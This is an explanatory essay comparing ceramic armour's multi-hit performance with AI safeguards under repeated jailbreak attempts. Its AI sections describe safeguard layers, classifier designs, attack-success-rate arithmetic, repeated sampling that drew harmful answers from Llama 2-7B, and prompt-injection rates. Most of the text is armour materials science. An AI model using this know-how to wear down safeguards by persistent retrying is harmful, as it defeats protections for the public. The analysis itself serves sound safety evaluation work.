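# Ceramic armour under repeated hits and AI safeguards under repeated jailbreak attempts

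## Armour, AI safeguards and what it means to lose protection

Ceramic-faced armour is light ballistic protection with a hard ceramic tile in front of a tough backing. Soldiers wear it as plates in body armour. The tile stops a bullet partly by breaking, so a second bullet that strikes the same plate may hit a weakened tile. Engineers call the ability to stop second and later projectiles multi-hit performance.

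Companies that offer AI models to the public also face repeated attacks. Their models can help with chemistry, biology and computer security, and people could use some of that help to cause harm. So the companies add safeguards, which are layers meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. An input that gets harmful help despite the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Attackers rarely give up after one try, and somebody who sends a hundred variants of a forbidden request is more likely to get an answer than somebody who sends one.

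Armour and AI safeguards both fail more often when people attack them more often. Armour fails partly because earlier hits damage it. It is much less obvious that repeated attacks weaken an AI model's safeguards, because a defence with a small, fixed chance of failing on each attempt will also fail eventually if people test it enough times.

### The tile and its backing

*Dynamic behaviour of ceramic armour systems*, a review by Rahbek and Johnsen (2015) for the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, describes how the armour's two layers work. The hard ceramic strike face blunts, fractures and erodes the projectile, and the soft backing of ballistic fibres absorbs the remaining energy. The usual ceramics, from lowest to highest performance, are aluminium oxide, silicon carbide and boron carbide, all of which are very hard for their weight.

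Ceramic armour will crack and crumble under a serious hit, and designers try to delay this as long as possible so that the projectile deforms and erodes more. One way to delay it is confinement, which uses covers, frames or backing to hold broken ceramic in place. Rahbek and Johnsen report that a frame around the tile's edge, a cover sheet of another material, or a better-chosen bond between cover and ceramic can improve performance against both single and multiple hits.

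Any damage from the first bullet stays in the plate. An engineer can see it by sectioning or X-raying the tile, without having to infer it from the results of later shots.

### The layers around a deployed model

AI developers also layer their safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse. In a 2026 post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic gives a similar list that also includes access controls.

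Refusal training works on the model itself. Developers show it harmful requests, including disguised ones, and train it to decline them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how well this layer works alone. With the production classifiers switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to beat its earlier models. Trained refusals are stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which change when the developer releases an update but not through ordinary use.

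A safety classifier is a separate model or probe that screens requests, replies or whole exchanges, and blocks those it scores as harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how one such system developed. The original version had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. It cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computing, and a coded reply could look innocent to the output classifier, which never saw the request. Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that reads the reply together with the request. This caught more attacks but required even more computing. The current design first screens all traffic with a probe that reads the model's internal activations and needs little computing, then sends only suspicious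 exchanges to the stronger check. This reduces the extra computing to about 1%.

Developers choose where their safeguards draw the line. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, which the company calls a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attacks but also annoys more legitimate users. The outer safeguards can also be separated from the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, and Fable has the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that let the company offer it to everyone.

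Account monitoring focuses on the user, and its reviewers can look back over weeks of activity, whereas a classifier may judge a single exchange. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag accounts or conversations, which trained staff then review in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI can disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

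No combination of these layers has stopped every attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records that the institute found a universal jailbreak (one method that works across many harmful requests) for every system it tested.

### Two success rates

One person may say that a safeguard "fails 1% of the time" and another that the same safeguard "fails 60% of the time" because they are using different rates.

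The per-attempt success rate, p, is the chance that the next attempt gets past the safeguard. The cumulative success rate, which researchers often write as ASR@N (attack success rate at N attempts), is the share of harmful requests that the model answers at least once within N attempts. A request that works once in 100 attempts counts as a success, just like one that works every time.

A short calculation links the two rates if each attempt is independent and p never changes. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

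**1 − (1 − p)^N**

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work through the case of p = 1%. After 90 attempts the chance of at least one success is about 60%. Nothing has happened to the safeguard in the meantime, and attempt 91 still has a 1% chance. A stronger safeguard postpones the climb without preventing it:

| Attempts | Cumulative rate if p = 1% | Cumulative rate if p = 0.1% |
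|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 90 | 59.5% | 8.6% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

The same arithmetic applies to armour. Suppose a certain bullet has a 1% chance of getting through a new plate. If 90 of these bullets are fired at 90 new plates, there is about a 60% chance that at least one gets through, even though no plate is hit more than once.

Nguyen and colleagues also put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, in plain wording with no jailbreak. The model complied with none of them when asked once. The researchers then collected 100 answers to each request without changing the model, using the sampling software's default randomness setting, and an AI grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The figure depends heavily on the grading method. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%, while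 a crude check that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases put it at 100%, because it counted incoherent rambling as success.

Developers now publish figures of this kind. In OpenAI's test of longer conversations, the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n, so the pass rate is one minus the attackers' cumulative success rate. The system card also gives results for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula, these results correspond to per-attempt rates of roughly 0.6% and 2.1%. These rates depend on the formula's assumption, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not fit attackers who adapt, or sets of requests that vary in difficulty.

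Attackers who adapt can also make averages misleading. Anthropic reports that its red-teamers, who attack its system so that it can fix the holes, made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. Someone who has found a hole can use it again, so their next attempt may be close to certain to succeed, even though the safeguard is exactly as strong as it was the day before. The average therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that attempt number 198,001 works.

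### Wear and state

Wear is a rise in the per-attempt success rate caused by earlier attempts, with the attacker's method held fixed. If an attacker switches to a cleverer prompt and gets through, the attacker has improved but the safeguard may not have changed, just as switching from a pistol to a rifle does not weaken an armour plate.

A cumulative success rate alone cannot show whether a safeguard is getting weaker. If a safeguard's per-attempt rate starts at 0.1% and climbs steadily to 1.9% by attempt 90, its cumulative rate at that point is about 60%, almost the same as for the safeguard that stayed at 1% throughout. But the next attempt is almost twice as likely to succeed against the weakened safeguard, and the gap will widen if the trend continues.

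Wear can occur only if something carries over from one attempt to the next. This is called state, and examples include a crack in a tile, the history of a conversation and a record on an account. A system with no state cannot wear, because earlier attempts don't affect how it responds to later ones.

AI services retain information from earlier interactions in some places but not in others. The model's weights stay fixed between updates. Within a conversation, the model reads the earlier turns before it writes each reply, but a new chat starts without that history unless the service has a memory feature. OpenAI notes that certain requests through its API have no lasting conversation identifier, so the system that monitors for agents exceeding their instructions cannot link those requests into one sequence.

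The effects of earlier attacks can also make an AI safeguard stronger, whereas repeated hits do not strengthen ceramic armour. Repeated attempts to get forbidden help can push an account over one of OpenAI's risk thresholds. The company may then monitor the account more closely, move it to stricter blocking or ban it. OpenAI also has the model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. On such an account, an attacker's 50th attempt could be harder than the first.

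These distinctions leave three positions on what happens when attackers keep trying. The first is that the safeguard wears, because earlier attempts have a lasting effect that makes the next identical attempt more likely to work. The second is that each attempt is independent, so the safeguard stays as it was and a persistent attacker gets more chances at the same odds. The third is that both sides learn. Attackers find better methods while developers patch holes and ban accounts, so the odds change without any damage to the safeguard. Each position could be true of a different layer of the same product.

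### An analogy still to test

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between AI safeguards and ceramic armour under repeated hits. It is an analogy to test, not an established claim about how AI systems fail.

AI safeguards are often compared to other physical systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends "defence in depth" for general-purpose AI, and mentions its popular name, the Swiss cheese model. Each layer is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The layers can include measures outside the model, such as controls on training data. Nuclear power is another common comparison. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats reactor safety as a strong motivating example but a bad model to copy directly. A spare pump is a sensible precaution in reactor hardware, but AI systems are software, which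 can fail in far more varied ways, and engineers find it harder to estimate how likely a safety mechanism is to fail. The same caution applies at least as much to comparisons with ceramic tiles.

Writing on AI safeguards already uses the language of material failure. In the subtitle of *Proprietary Problems*, a report for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) write that leading closed models "collapse under iterative pressure", which sounds like wear. Their argument, however, is about testing. They say single-prompt success rates may be too thin a basis for safety decisions, because tests over several turns rank the models differently and expose different failures. That could be true whether or not repeated attempts weaken a model's defences.

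The ceramic comparison adds the effect of earlier attacks to the Swiss cheese model, in which the holes stay the same however often they are probed. A bullet changes the tile it hits, and if AI safeguards behave like the tile, the same prompt from the same kind of user should be more likely to succeed against a safeguard that has already been attacked than against a fresh one.

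## How a hit damages a ceramic tile

A rifle bullet does most of its damage to a ceramic tile within a few tens of microseconds (µs, millionths of a second). In that time the bullet flattens against the surface, cracks spread to the edges of the tile, and the ceramic in front of the bullet breaks into fine rubble. A tile full of cracks can still stop a bullet, but one that has a crater or has come away from its backing may protect much less.

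### Strong under pressure, weak under tension

Aluminium oxide, or alumina, is the cheapest of the common armour ceramics. It typically takes a pressure of about 2,600 megapascals (MPa) to crush alumina but only about 262 MPa of tension to pull it apart, according to Mourmans's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Sphere and Bullet Impact Cone Crack Correlation in Armour Ceramics*.

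Ceramic is weaker under tension than under compression because manufacturing leaves tiny pores and cracks in it. Compression pushes the two sides of a crack together, so the material can still carry the load. Tension pulls the sides apart and concentrates the stress at the crack's tip. In a metal, the material at the tip would stretch and blunt the crack, but the atomic bonds in a ceramic are too rigid for that, so the crack spreads.

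The standard formula, which goes back to the engineer A. A. Griffith, gives the tensile stress σ at which a crack starts to grow:

**σ = K / √(πc)**

Here c is half the crack length, and K is the fracture toughness, the material's resistance to crack growth. Alumina has a toughness of 4 to 5 MPa√m, so at 262 MPa a flaw about 0.2 mm long is enough to start a break. The length needed to start a break is proportional to the square of K, so steel, with a toughness of 50 to 80 MPa√m, can contain a crack 100 to 400 times longer under the same stress without breaking.

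A bullet mostly compresses a tile, and compression is the load ceramic resists best. But the impact also stretches the ceramic, which starts cracks around the rim of the contact area, along the back face as the tile bends, and inside the tile when the shock wave reflects.

### From first contact to penetration

In *Time-Resolved Penetration of B4C Tiles by the APM2 Bullet*, Anderson, Burkins and colleagues (2005) X-rayed armour-piercing rifle bullets as they struck boron carbide tiles at about 834 metres per second. The tiles were 7.62 mm thick and backed by 6.6 mm of aluminium. Each shot gave one picture, at a different moment, so the sequence combines ten shots. The bullet weighs just under 11 g and has a very hard steel core behind a lead tip, all inside a metal jacket.

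For the first 8 or 9 µs, only the bullet's soft tip and jacket press on the tile, because the steel core starts about 7 mm further back. When the core arrives, it doesn't penetrate at first either. Its front end erodes, and the debris spreads sideways over the face of the tile. Engineers call this erosion without penetration "dwell". In these tests it lasted until about 18 µs after first contact, by which time the bullet had shrunk from 35 mm to about 22 mm long.

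According to the US National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012), the ceramic surface acts as an elastic barrier, and the armour is more effective the longer the dwell lasts. Hardness helps prolong dwell, and the alumina that Mourmans tested is about twice as hard as the steel core of a comparable armour-piercing bullet. But Rahbek and Johnsen review experiments with long metal rods at the Swedish defence research agency FOI, in which the speed needed to penetrate four kinds of silicon carbide rose with their toughness and showed no clear link to their hardness. This suggests that resistance to cracking matters even during dwell.

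Anderson and colleagues' target was too thin to stop the bullet. In their simulation of the same impact, the bullet begins to move quickly into the tile between 21 and 23 µs and leaves the target at 550 metres per second. By then it has lost more than half its kinetic energy, not counting the loss from metal that has worn off.

While the bullet is still at the surface, a wave of compression travels through the tile. In alumina it moves at roughly 10 km per second, so it crosses a 10 mm tile in about 1 µs. When it reaches the glue between the tile and its backing, much of it reflects back into the ceramic as tension, according to *Impact of adhesive layer properties on ceramic multi-layered ballistic armour systems*, a review by Jull, Dekker and Amaral (2024) from the Dutch research organisation TNO. The glue gives way more easily than the ceramic, so the back face of the tile springs outwards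 and pulls on the material next to it.

The size of the reflection depends on acoustic impedance, Z, which is a material's density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. The share of the wave's energy that returns is:

**((Z₁ − Z₂) / (Z₁ + Z₂))²**

Alumina has an impedance of about 45 million rayls, the unit of acoustic impedance. A soft polyurethane glue with an impedance of 0.5 million rayls reflects about 96% of the energy that reaches it from the tile, and an epoxy at 2 million reflects about 84%. Jull and colleagues use this comparison to argue that even a slightly closer match in impedance can delay the tile's failure. This is hard to test because glues with a higher impedance also tend to be stiffer, which also helps delay failure.

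Tension can do a lot of damage without any crushing. *Damage in Armor Ceramics Subjected to High-Strain-Rate Dynamic Loadings* (Forquin and Cosculluela, 2022) shows a slice through a 20 mm silicon carbide tile on a steel backing after a steel cylinder struck it at 250 metres per second. The impact was too slow to crush the ceramic, but it left cracks every 0.2 to 0.5 mm. Some start at the back face, where the wave reflected. Others run parallel to the faces inside the tile, probably where returning waves crossed. In a related test, researchers struck tiles on the edge and filmed the cracks spreading with a high-speed camera. A steel backing made no apparent difference to the damage in the first 3 µs, but it seemed to limit these parallel cracks over the next 2 µs, as expected if reflected waves cause them.

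The cone crack starts at or just below the surface, around the bullet's contact area, and spreads downwards and outwards until it cuts a cone of ceramic loose from the tile. Mourmans describes X-ray experiments with 1.5 mm balls on silicon carbide in which the cone crack appeared within the first microsecond, before any other crack. It can form while the projectile is still dwelling on the surface. *Incipient Fracture of Ceramics Under Ballistic Impact* reports X-ray images of copper rods striking boron carbide and silicon carbide. At the lowest speeds, the images showed signs of cone cracking together with dwell. At higher speeds, the ceramic broke into a mass of fragments and the rods began to penetrate.

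The cone helps the armour by spreading the bullet's force over more of the backing. Mourmans fired steel balls and armour-piercing bullets at bare tiles and measured the angle between the side of the cone and the line of fire. In 10 mm alumina, the balls made a cone of about 42°, and some of the faster ones made another at about 58°. Mourmans captured only one bullet impact on 10 mm alumina on video, and it produced two cones, at 62° and 72°. The 62° cone would be roughly 45 mm wide at the back of the tile, about six times the width of the bullet. However, a second bullet that lands anywhere within that area will hit ceramic that has already broken loose.

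Radial cracks start on the back face of the tile. The bullet pushes the middle of the tile backwards, which bends the tile and stretches its back face. Cracks open directly behind the point of impact, run outwards like the spokes of a wheel and grow towards the front. A soft or thick layer of glue makes the cracking worse because it lets the tile bend further.

Simons (2020) used a computer model to work out the order of these cracks in *Ceramic material under ballistic loading*, a doctoral thesis at TU Delft. The cone crack forms first, then the radial cracks, and then, as the projectile rebounds, lateral cracks that run roughly parallel to the tile's faces. Delta, the university's magazine, reported that in the model the radial cracks start about 5 µs after impact and an alumina tile breaks up within 10 µs. The article links the radial cracks to the shock wave reaching the back of the tile.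 That is probably not the whole explanation, since the wave would cross a 10 mm tile several times in 5 µs, and Simons warns in the thesis that simple wave arguments soon fail in this problem. Bending takes longer to build up, so it fits the timing better.

The model's timings do not transfer directly to a rifle bullet. Simons compared the model with experiments in which a steel ball of about 1 g struck alumina at up to 300 metres per second. The bullets in the X-ray tests were about ten times heavier and nearly three times faster. The gentler test is useful because it leaves the tile in recognisable pieces. A real bullet often pulverises the ceramic so thoroughly that researchers can't reconstruct how it broke.

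But if a tile can break up within 10 µs, how could another tile still hold a much more powerful bullet at its surface after 18 µs?

### Why cracks alone do not let a bullet through

A crack is too narrow for a bullet to pass through. The pieces on either side are still in the bullet's path, and the backing and the surrounding ceramic hold them in place.

In a 1990 study, Shockey and colleagues struck ceramic blocks 25 mm thick with steel balls at moderate speeds and long rods at high speeds. Rahbek and Johnsen recount that faster impacts produced more kinds of crack without any penetration: rings on the surface, then cones, then radial and lateral cracks. Shockey and colleagues concluded that a projectile can penetrate only after a densely microcracked zone forms directly ahead of it. A very thin tile with poor backing may be an exception, because the bullet might push whole pieces out of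 its path.

Comminution, the crushing of ceramic into fine fragments, takes place in the densely cracked zone directly under the projectile. Tension and shear fill the material with microscopic cracks, and pressure then crushes it. The process starts some way below the surface, where the shear stress is highest. In the FOI experiments, penetration began when the crushed region had grown up to the surface. Boron carbide also weakens at around 20,000 MPa, a pressure that armour-piercing bullets can produce at close range. Its crystal structure starts to collapse into a disordered form, and its resistance to shear drops sharply.

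Anderson and colleagues' computer model supports Shockey's account. An earlier version weakened the ceramic as fast as cracks could travel, which was much too fast to match experiments, so they slowed the damage by a factor of about 20. They explain that cracks cross the tile quickly but leave large pieces in the bullet's path, which the bullet must grind into powder before it can advance. They chose the factor of 20 to fit the data, so it is not independent proof, but the earlier version's failure suggests that cracking alone does not destroy the ceramic's strength.

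Crushed ceramic still resists a bullet as long as its fragments are confined. Tightly fitting fragments lock in place instead of flowing as loose powder does. In work by Lankford that Rahbek and Johnsen describe, interlocked fragments were three to four times stiffer than powder under rapid loading. In Anderson and colleagues' model, crushed boron carbide under high pressure can carry up to 4,000 MPa, about a third of the intact material's strength.

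The bullet eventually pushes the fragments sideways and back out through the front of the tile. This clears its path, but the fragments also grind away at the bullet as they leave. Large fragments are harder to push aside than small ones. Sapphire, a single crystal of aluminium oxide, is harder than ordinary alumina, yet Rahbek and Johnsen report that even low-quality alumina performed better in ballistic tests. The sapphire shattered into fine fragments, while the alumina broke into bigger pieces that stayed in the bullet's way for longer. Sapphire's lower toughness probably also contributed to its worse performance.

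Confinement makes it harder for fragments to escape. X-ray images by Sarva and colleagues suggest that a thin front cover forces crushed ceramic to flow towards the projectile, eroding the projectile more. Pressure from the sides also strengthens the ceramic. Simons notes that a material that snaps under tension can deform considerably before it fails if the surrounding pressure is high enough.

In another set of tests that Rahbek and Johnsen review, Savio and colleagues fired armour-piercing bullets at boron carbide and measured how far they went into the block behind it. An aluminium ring around the ceramic reduced the depth by 19%, and a steel ring by 34%. Steel is a closer acoustic match to boron carbide, so less of the shock wave reflects at the edge. A soft cover on the front can also help. When Holmquist and colleagues placed a copper disc on silicon carbide, the speed that long rods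 needed to penetrate it rose from 822 to 1,538 metres per second.

### What one hit leaves behind

Steel armour absorbs much of a bullet's energy by deforming, and its toughness keeps cracks from running far. A hit leaves a dent or a hole, but the steel a short distance away usually stays in one piece. Steel is about twice as dense as alumina, though, which makes it heavy to wear. Ceramic is lighter but brittle, so one hit can damage the whole tile and sometimes the tiles around it.

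The cracks often do the least harm, because the pieces are still in the bullet's path. Plates that researchers cracked on purpose lost only a little stopping power when a good cover held the pieces together. But an open crack acts like an extra edge inside the tile. Shock waves reflect from it as tension, and the tile can no longer bend as one piece, so it spreads the next bullet's force over less of the backing.

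A tile's fibre cover partly determines how far its cracks open. Crouch, whose tests Rahbek and Johnsen review, X-rayed body armour plates after a hit and found more radial cracks in plates with strong covers than in bare ones. But the strongest cover held the cracks almost shut, so they were hardly visible. Old cracks can also limit new ones. In a bare tile, cracks from the second and third shots mostly stopped when they reached radial cracks from the first.

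Hot-pressed boron carbide works well against a single hit but is very brittle. For plates that have to stop several hits, manufacturers often use a reaction-bonded version instead, although it usually performs a little worse on the first hit.

Crushed material is a more serious problem, but mainly when a later bullet lands on or near the same spot. The earlier bullet has already crushed the ceramic there, so the later one should dwell on the surface only briefly, if at all, and it keeps more of its length and its hard tip. Some of the ceramic has also left the tile. The backing may then have to stop a nearly intact rifle bullet, which ballistic fibres cannot reliably do on their own.

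The first hit can also destroy some of the tile's confinement. It may tear the cover, loosen the frame or leave a crater beside otherwise sound ceramic. When a second bullet strikes nearby, fragments can move into the empty space instead of staying locked together. The ceramic there has also lost some of the sideways pressure that would have strengthened it. Savio's results give a rough idea of how much confinement helps, but those tests compared fresh targets and did not measure the effect of losing confinement between shots.

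A tile can also separate from its backing, which engineers call delamination. During the impact, the broken ceramic moves sideways and the backing bulges, which stretches the glue until it fails. In Anderson and colleagues' X-rays, the back of the tile had moved more than 4 mm by 35 µs. A tile without firm support bends more when the next bullet hits, so it breaks sooner, and loose pieces may fall off.

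The damage from a hit can extend well beyond the visible hole. Shen and colleagues, whose work the TNO review covers, compared a stiff epoxy glue with a soft polyurethane one. The epoxy did better on the first hit, with a penetration depth of 2.7 mm against 3.1 mm for the polyurethane. But the epoxy could stretch by only about 10% before it failed, and it failed over roughly 80% of the bonded area. The polyurethane could stretch by 400% and failed only around the point of impact, so the panel could still take a second hit. Jull and colleagues write that nobody has yet made a glue for this kind of armour that is both stiff and stretchy, which forces designers to trade protection against the first bullet for protection against later ones.

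They also state that armour offers no protection once the tile has completely delaminated. That goes further than their evidence, since the same review lists the performance of delaminated tiles among the things researchers still need to measure. The more modest claim that a strong bond helps has better support. Harris and colleagues found that treating silicon carbide with a laser raised the shear strength of its bond from 6 to 28 MPa. When they later tested armour panels with different surface treatments, only the laser-treated panel stopped all four shots.

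Some armour, especially on vehicles, consists of many separate tiles so that a crack in one does not run through the rest. A hit can still damage the neighbouring tiles, because the struck tile moves sideways and pushes against them, and the bulging backing strains their glue. Seifert and colleagues found that a softer glue allowed more sideways movement and more damage to the surrounding tiles. A runnier glue helped because it flowed into the gaps between tiles, cushioned the movement and kept cracks from crossing. Zaera and colleagues found less damage in neighbouring tiles when the glue was thicker, although a thin layer gave the best protection against the first hit. A second bullet can therefore meet cracked ceramic or a weakened bond even in a tile that has not been hit before.

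## How much protection a damaged plate keeps

In tests, damaged ceramic armour usually kept most of its stopping power, although some kinds of damage reduced it far more than others. Researchers cracked plates on purpose, shattered tiles with explosives and shot the same plate several times to check the common claim that ceramic armour protects against only one hit.

### Cracked plates

Many of these experiments measure V50, the speed at which a given bullet gets through the armour half the time. Testers estimate it by averaging the speeds of several shots, half of which got through. Each shot normally needs a fresh ceramic test piece, so estimating a single V50 can use up a lot of ceramic.

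Horsfall and Buckley (1996), whose work Rahbek and Johnsen review, compared intact alumina tiles with tiles that had one crack through their full thickness. A glass-fibre composite covered the cracked tiles front and back and held the crack closed. The bullets landed close to the crack, yet V50 fell only from 764 to 740 metres per second, or 3%. A bullet's energy grows with the square of its speed, so the cracked tiles could handle about 6% less energy. Horsfall and Buckley attributed the small drop to the covers, which kept the ceramic under the bullet squeezed together despite the crack.

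Watson and colleagues (2007) tested real body-armour plates against a national requirement for V50. Undamaged plates from six production batches beat the requirement by 16 to 24%. Plates from the same batches with deliberate cracks visible on an X-ray lost 7 to 8% but still beat the requirement by 15%. Plates with fine cracks from ordinary service beat it by 10 to 12%, and plates that had failed inspection because of visible damage beat it by 12%.

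These plates started well above the requirement. After the same loss, a plate that started only 16% above the requirement would have finished about 7% above it, and one that only just met it when new would have fallen below it.

Some plates did much worse. *What is the effect of composite covers on ceramics in hard armour*, a later review by Johnsen and Rahbek, describes a 2018 study by Azevedo, Vervoort and Coghe in which cracks cut V50 by around 30%, equivalent to a drop of about half in bullet energy. These were single-hit plates with no composite cover on the front or back of the ceramic. The missing covers are the most likely cause, though single-hit plates may differ from multi-hit ones in other ways. Broos and Gunters (2007) also found a loss of protection when cracks were so wide that their faces no longer touched.

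Deliberately cracking a plate does less damage than shooting it, because it leaves no crater or crushed ceramic. These losses are therefore probably a better guide to a dropped plate than to one that has stopped a bullet.

### Shattered ceramic

Horsfall, Edwards and Hallas (2010), in *Ballistic and physical properties of highly fractured alumina*, tested ceramic in a state closer to the crushed zone under a bullet. They laid a steel plate over an alumina tile and set off a small explosive charge, whose shock passed through the steel and shattered the tile. A steel frame held the pieces together. According to Appleby-Thomas, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *On the effects of powder morphology on the post-comminution ballistic strength*, an aluminium block already sat directly beneath the tile, so Horsfall's team could shoot the rubble without disturbing it. They fired armour-piercing bullets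 at about 950 metres per second and measured how deep each one went into the aluminium.

The shattered alumina was about 40% as stiff as the intact material, but it kept about 70% of its ballistic efficiency, a score based on how much the ceramic reduces the bullet's penetration. It still broke the bullet's hard core. Alumina powder pressed into the same kind of frame had about 60% of the intact material's efficiency and did less damage to the core.

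One possible reason for the difference is that the shattered tile's angular fragments rub against each other more than the powder's round grains do. The powder was also less well confined, with about a third of its volume empty. Appleby-Thomas and colleagues later tested the effect of shape by shooting angular and round alumina powders pressed into aluminium cups. They found strong signs that shape matters, but their round grains were also smaller, which makes it harder to separate the effects of shape and size.

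Once a ceramic has shattered, its original strength may matter little. In *Ballistic behaviour of explosively shattered alumina and silicon carbide targets*, Nanda, Appleby-Thomas and colleagues (2011) shattered three ceramics of different strengths in the same kind of frame and found that all three then performed about equally well. If the same is true inside a real plate, a stronger ceramic helps mainly against the first bullet to hit any one spot. But the team used different explosive charges for different ceramics and did not systematically study the fragments, so the similarity could partly reflect how thoroughly each tile broke.

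The 70% figure is probably too high for a real plate, because the explosive left the fragments in a steel frame on top of solid metal. A bullet throws some of the fragments out, and the much softer backing of body armour bends, which gives the rest room to move.

### Three shots at one plate

Crouch (2014) fired three armour-piercing bullets at each of several full-sized body armour plates, at around 870 to 890 metres per second. The plates had 9 mm of silicon carbide in front of a polyethylene fibre backing. Some had a fibre-composite cover around the ceramic, and others had only a thin polymer film or nothing. A block of clay sat behind each plate, and the depth of the dent showed how hard the plate had pushed backwards.

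Plates with fibre-composite covers made shallower dents than bare plates on the first, second and third shots, even though they had more cracks. Johnsen and Rahbek report an average of 16 radial cracks in a covered plate and 10.8 in a bare one. Because the covers held the extra cracks shut, counting cracks on an X-ray would have ranked the plates in the wrong order.

Crouch's experiment is the closest of these to what happens to a soldier's plate, but it measured the dent, which shows how hard the stopped bullet would have hit the wearer. Unlike V50, a dent doesn't show how much faster a bullet the plate could still have stopped. Rahbek and Johnsen warn that reliable data on later hits are hard to get because so many factors that could affect the result change at once.

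### Distance, covers and glue

*Finite Element Analysis of Ballistic Resistance Performance Degradation* (Di Fulvio, 2026) simulates bullets hitting a body armour plate at different distances from earlier damage. In one set of runs the damage came from previous bullets, and in the other it was a single crack through the ceramic. In both sets, the plate's performance depended strongly on the distance, whether measured by the bullet's speed after it left the plate or by the dent in the clay behind.

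As a rough guide, if the cone crack is about 45 mm wide, like the one in Mourmans's bullet test, a second bullet has to land more than about 20 mm from the first to miss the loosened ceramic. A bullet that lands 100 mm away in the same plate may hit only a few long cracks, which a good cover can hold shut.

A cover adds weight, so a designer with a fixed weight limit has to use thinner ceramic. Rahbek and colleagues (2023) compared alumina targets of equal total weight, all with a plastic backing. The bare tile was 7.4 mm thick and had a V50 of 586 metres per second. A 7.0 mm tile in a woven glass-fibre wrap had a V50 of 536. Winding straight glass-fibre yarn tightly around the tile instead gave a V50 of 622, higher than that of the bare tile. All of these were first hits on undamaged targets. The woven wrap therefore reduced protection against the first bullet, which may be acceptable if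 the plate has to stop more.

Choosing a glue involves a similar trade-off, but a much less even one. In one of the studies that Jull and colleagues review, Seifert and colleagues measured a V50 of 927 metres per second with a stiff epoxy glue and 911 with a more flexible polyurethane, a difference of less than 2%. In another, they filmed the edges of ceramic panels during impact and saw the polyurethane stretch by as much as 330% without failing. The epoxies they tested could stretch by only 2% and 64%, and they detached from the ceramic. A designer who expects several hits would therefore lose very little first-hit protection by choosing the stretchier glue, at least in armour like Seifert's. The glue can also be too thin, because a very thin layer tears more easily. López-Puente and colleagues found that a layer about 0.3 mm thick gave the best first-hit protection in the armour they studied.

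### The price of smaller tiles

Dividing the ceramic into separate tiles limits the damage from each hit to a smaller area. But Best (2019), in *A numerical study of a nacre-inspired ballistic armour system*, found in simulations that a single solid plate gives the best protection against one shot, and that any joint running through the ceramic makes that protection much worse.

A bullet always hits a small tile near an edge, which reflects the shock wave and gives the fragments less support from the side. A small tile also limits how wide the cone can spread, so the bullet's force falls on a smaller area of the backing.

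*The design of mosaic armour* (Hazell, Roberson and Moutinho, 2008) tested how small a ceramic tile can be before it protects less. Square silicon carbide tiles 85, 60, 50 or 33 mm wide were glued to polycarbonate, and each was hit in the centre with an armour-piercing bullet to measure how far the bullet went into the plastic. Rahbek and Johnsen give the resulting threshold as at least 70 mm for a tile 7.5 mm thick, which falls between the tested widths of 60 and 85 mm. At TNO, Carton and Roebroeks found that alumina tiles 8 mm thick took much less energy out of a similar bullet once they were smaller than 60 mm.

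Zhao, Han and colleagues, in *Enhanced bi-layer mosaic armor*, put the threshold at about 50 mm in a simulation of a blunt steel cylinder striking 5 mm alumina. All three thresholds are roughly seven to ten times the tile's thickness. This ratio may be a useful rule of thumb, but it could also be a coincidence, because the ceramics, projectiles and backings differed.

Hexagonal tiles help a little because their centres are further from the nearest edge than those of square tiles of the same area. Many vehicle manufacturers use hexagons for this reason.

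Smaller tiles are useful only if the undamaged ones stay on the backing. Zhao and colleagues fired steel cylinders at panels made of 5 mm of alumina glued to aluminium with epoxy. A single ceramic plate stopped a cylinder at 567 metres per second but not at 636. An array of 20 mm tiles was weaker, stopping one at 461 but not at 510. After a single shot even the unbroken tiles came off, leaving no ceramic to stop a second.

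In the third panel, each tile sat in its own cell of an aluminium honeycomb. The panel stopped a cylinder at 507 metres per second but not at 561, so its stopping power was between that of the other two panels. Only the struck tile was destroyed. Zhao and colleagues estimated the panel's resistance to later shots from single-shot data, using an American researcher's method for tiled armour, and did not test it directly.

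### A tiled array under random fire

de Rosset (2005), in *Patterned armor performance evaluation*, worked out how to estimate the chance that a tiled array survives a given number of hits. The simplest version assumes that every hit is equally likely to land anywhere on the array, that each tile stops exactly one bullet, and that a hit leaves the neighbouring tiles unharmed. The armour then fails as soon as two bullets strike the same tile.

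Take an array of 100 tiles. The first bullet always meets a fresh tile. The second has a 99 in 100 chance of doing so, the third 98 in 100, and so on. For N tiles and n hits, the chance that no tile is struck twice is:

**P(n) = (N/N) × ((N − 1)/N) × … × ((N − n + 1)/N)**

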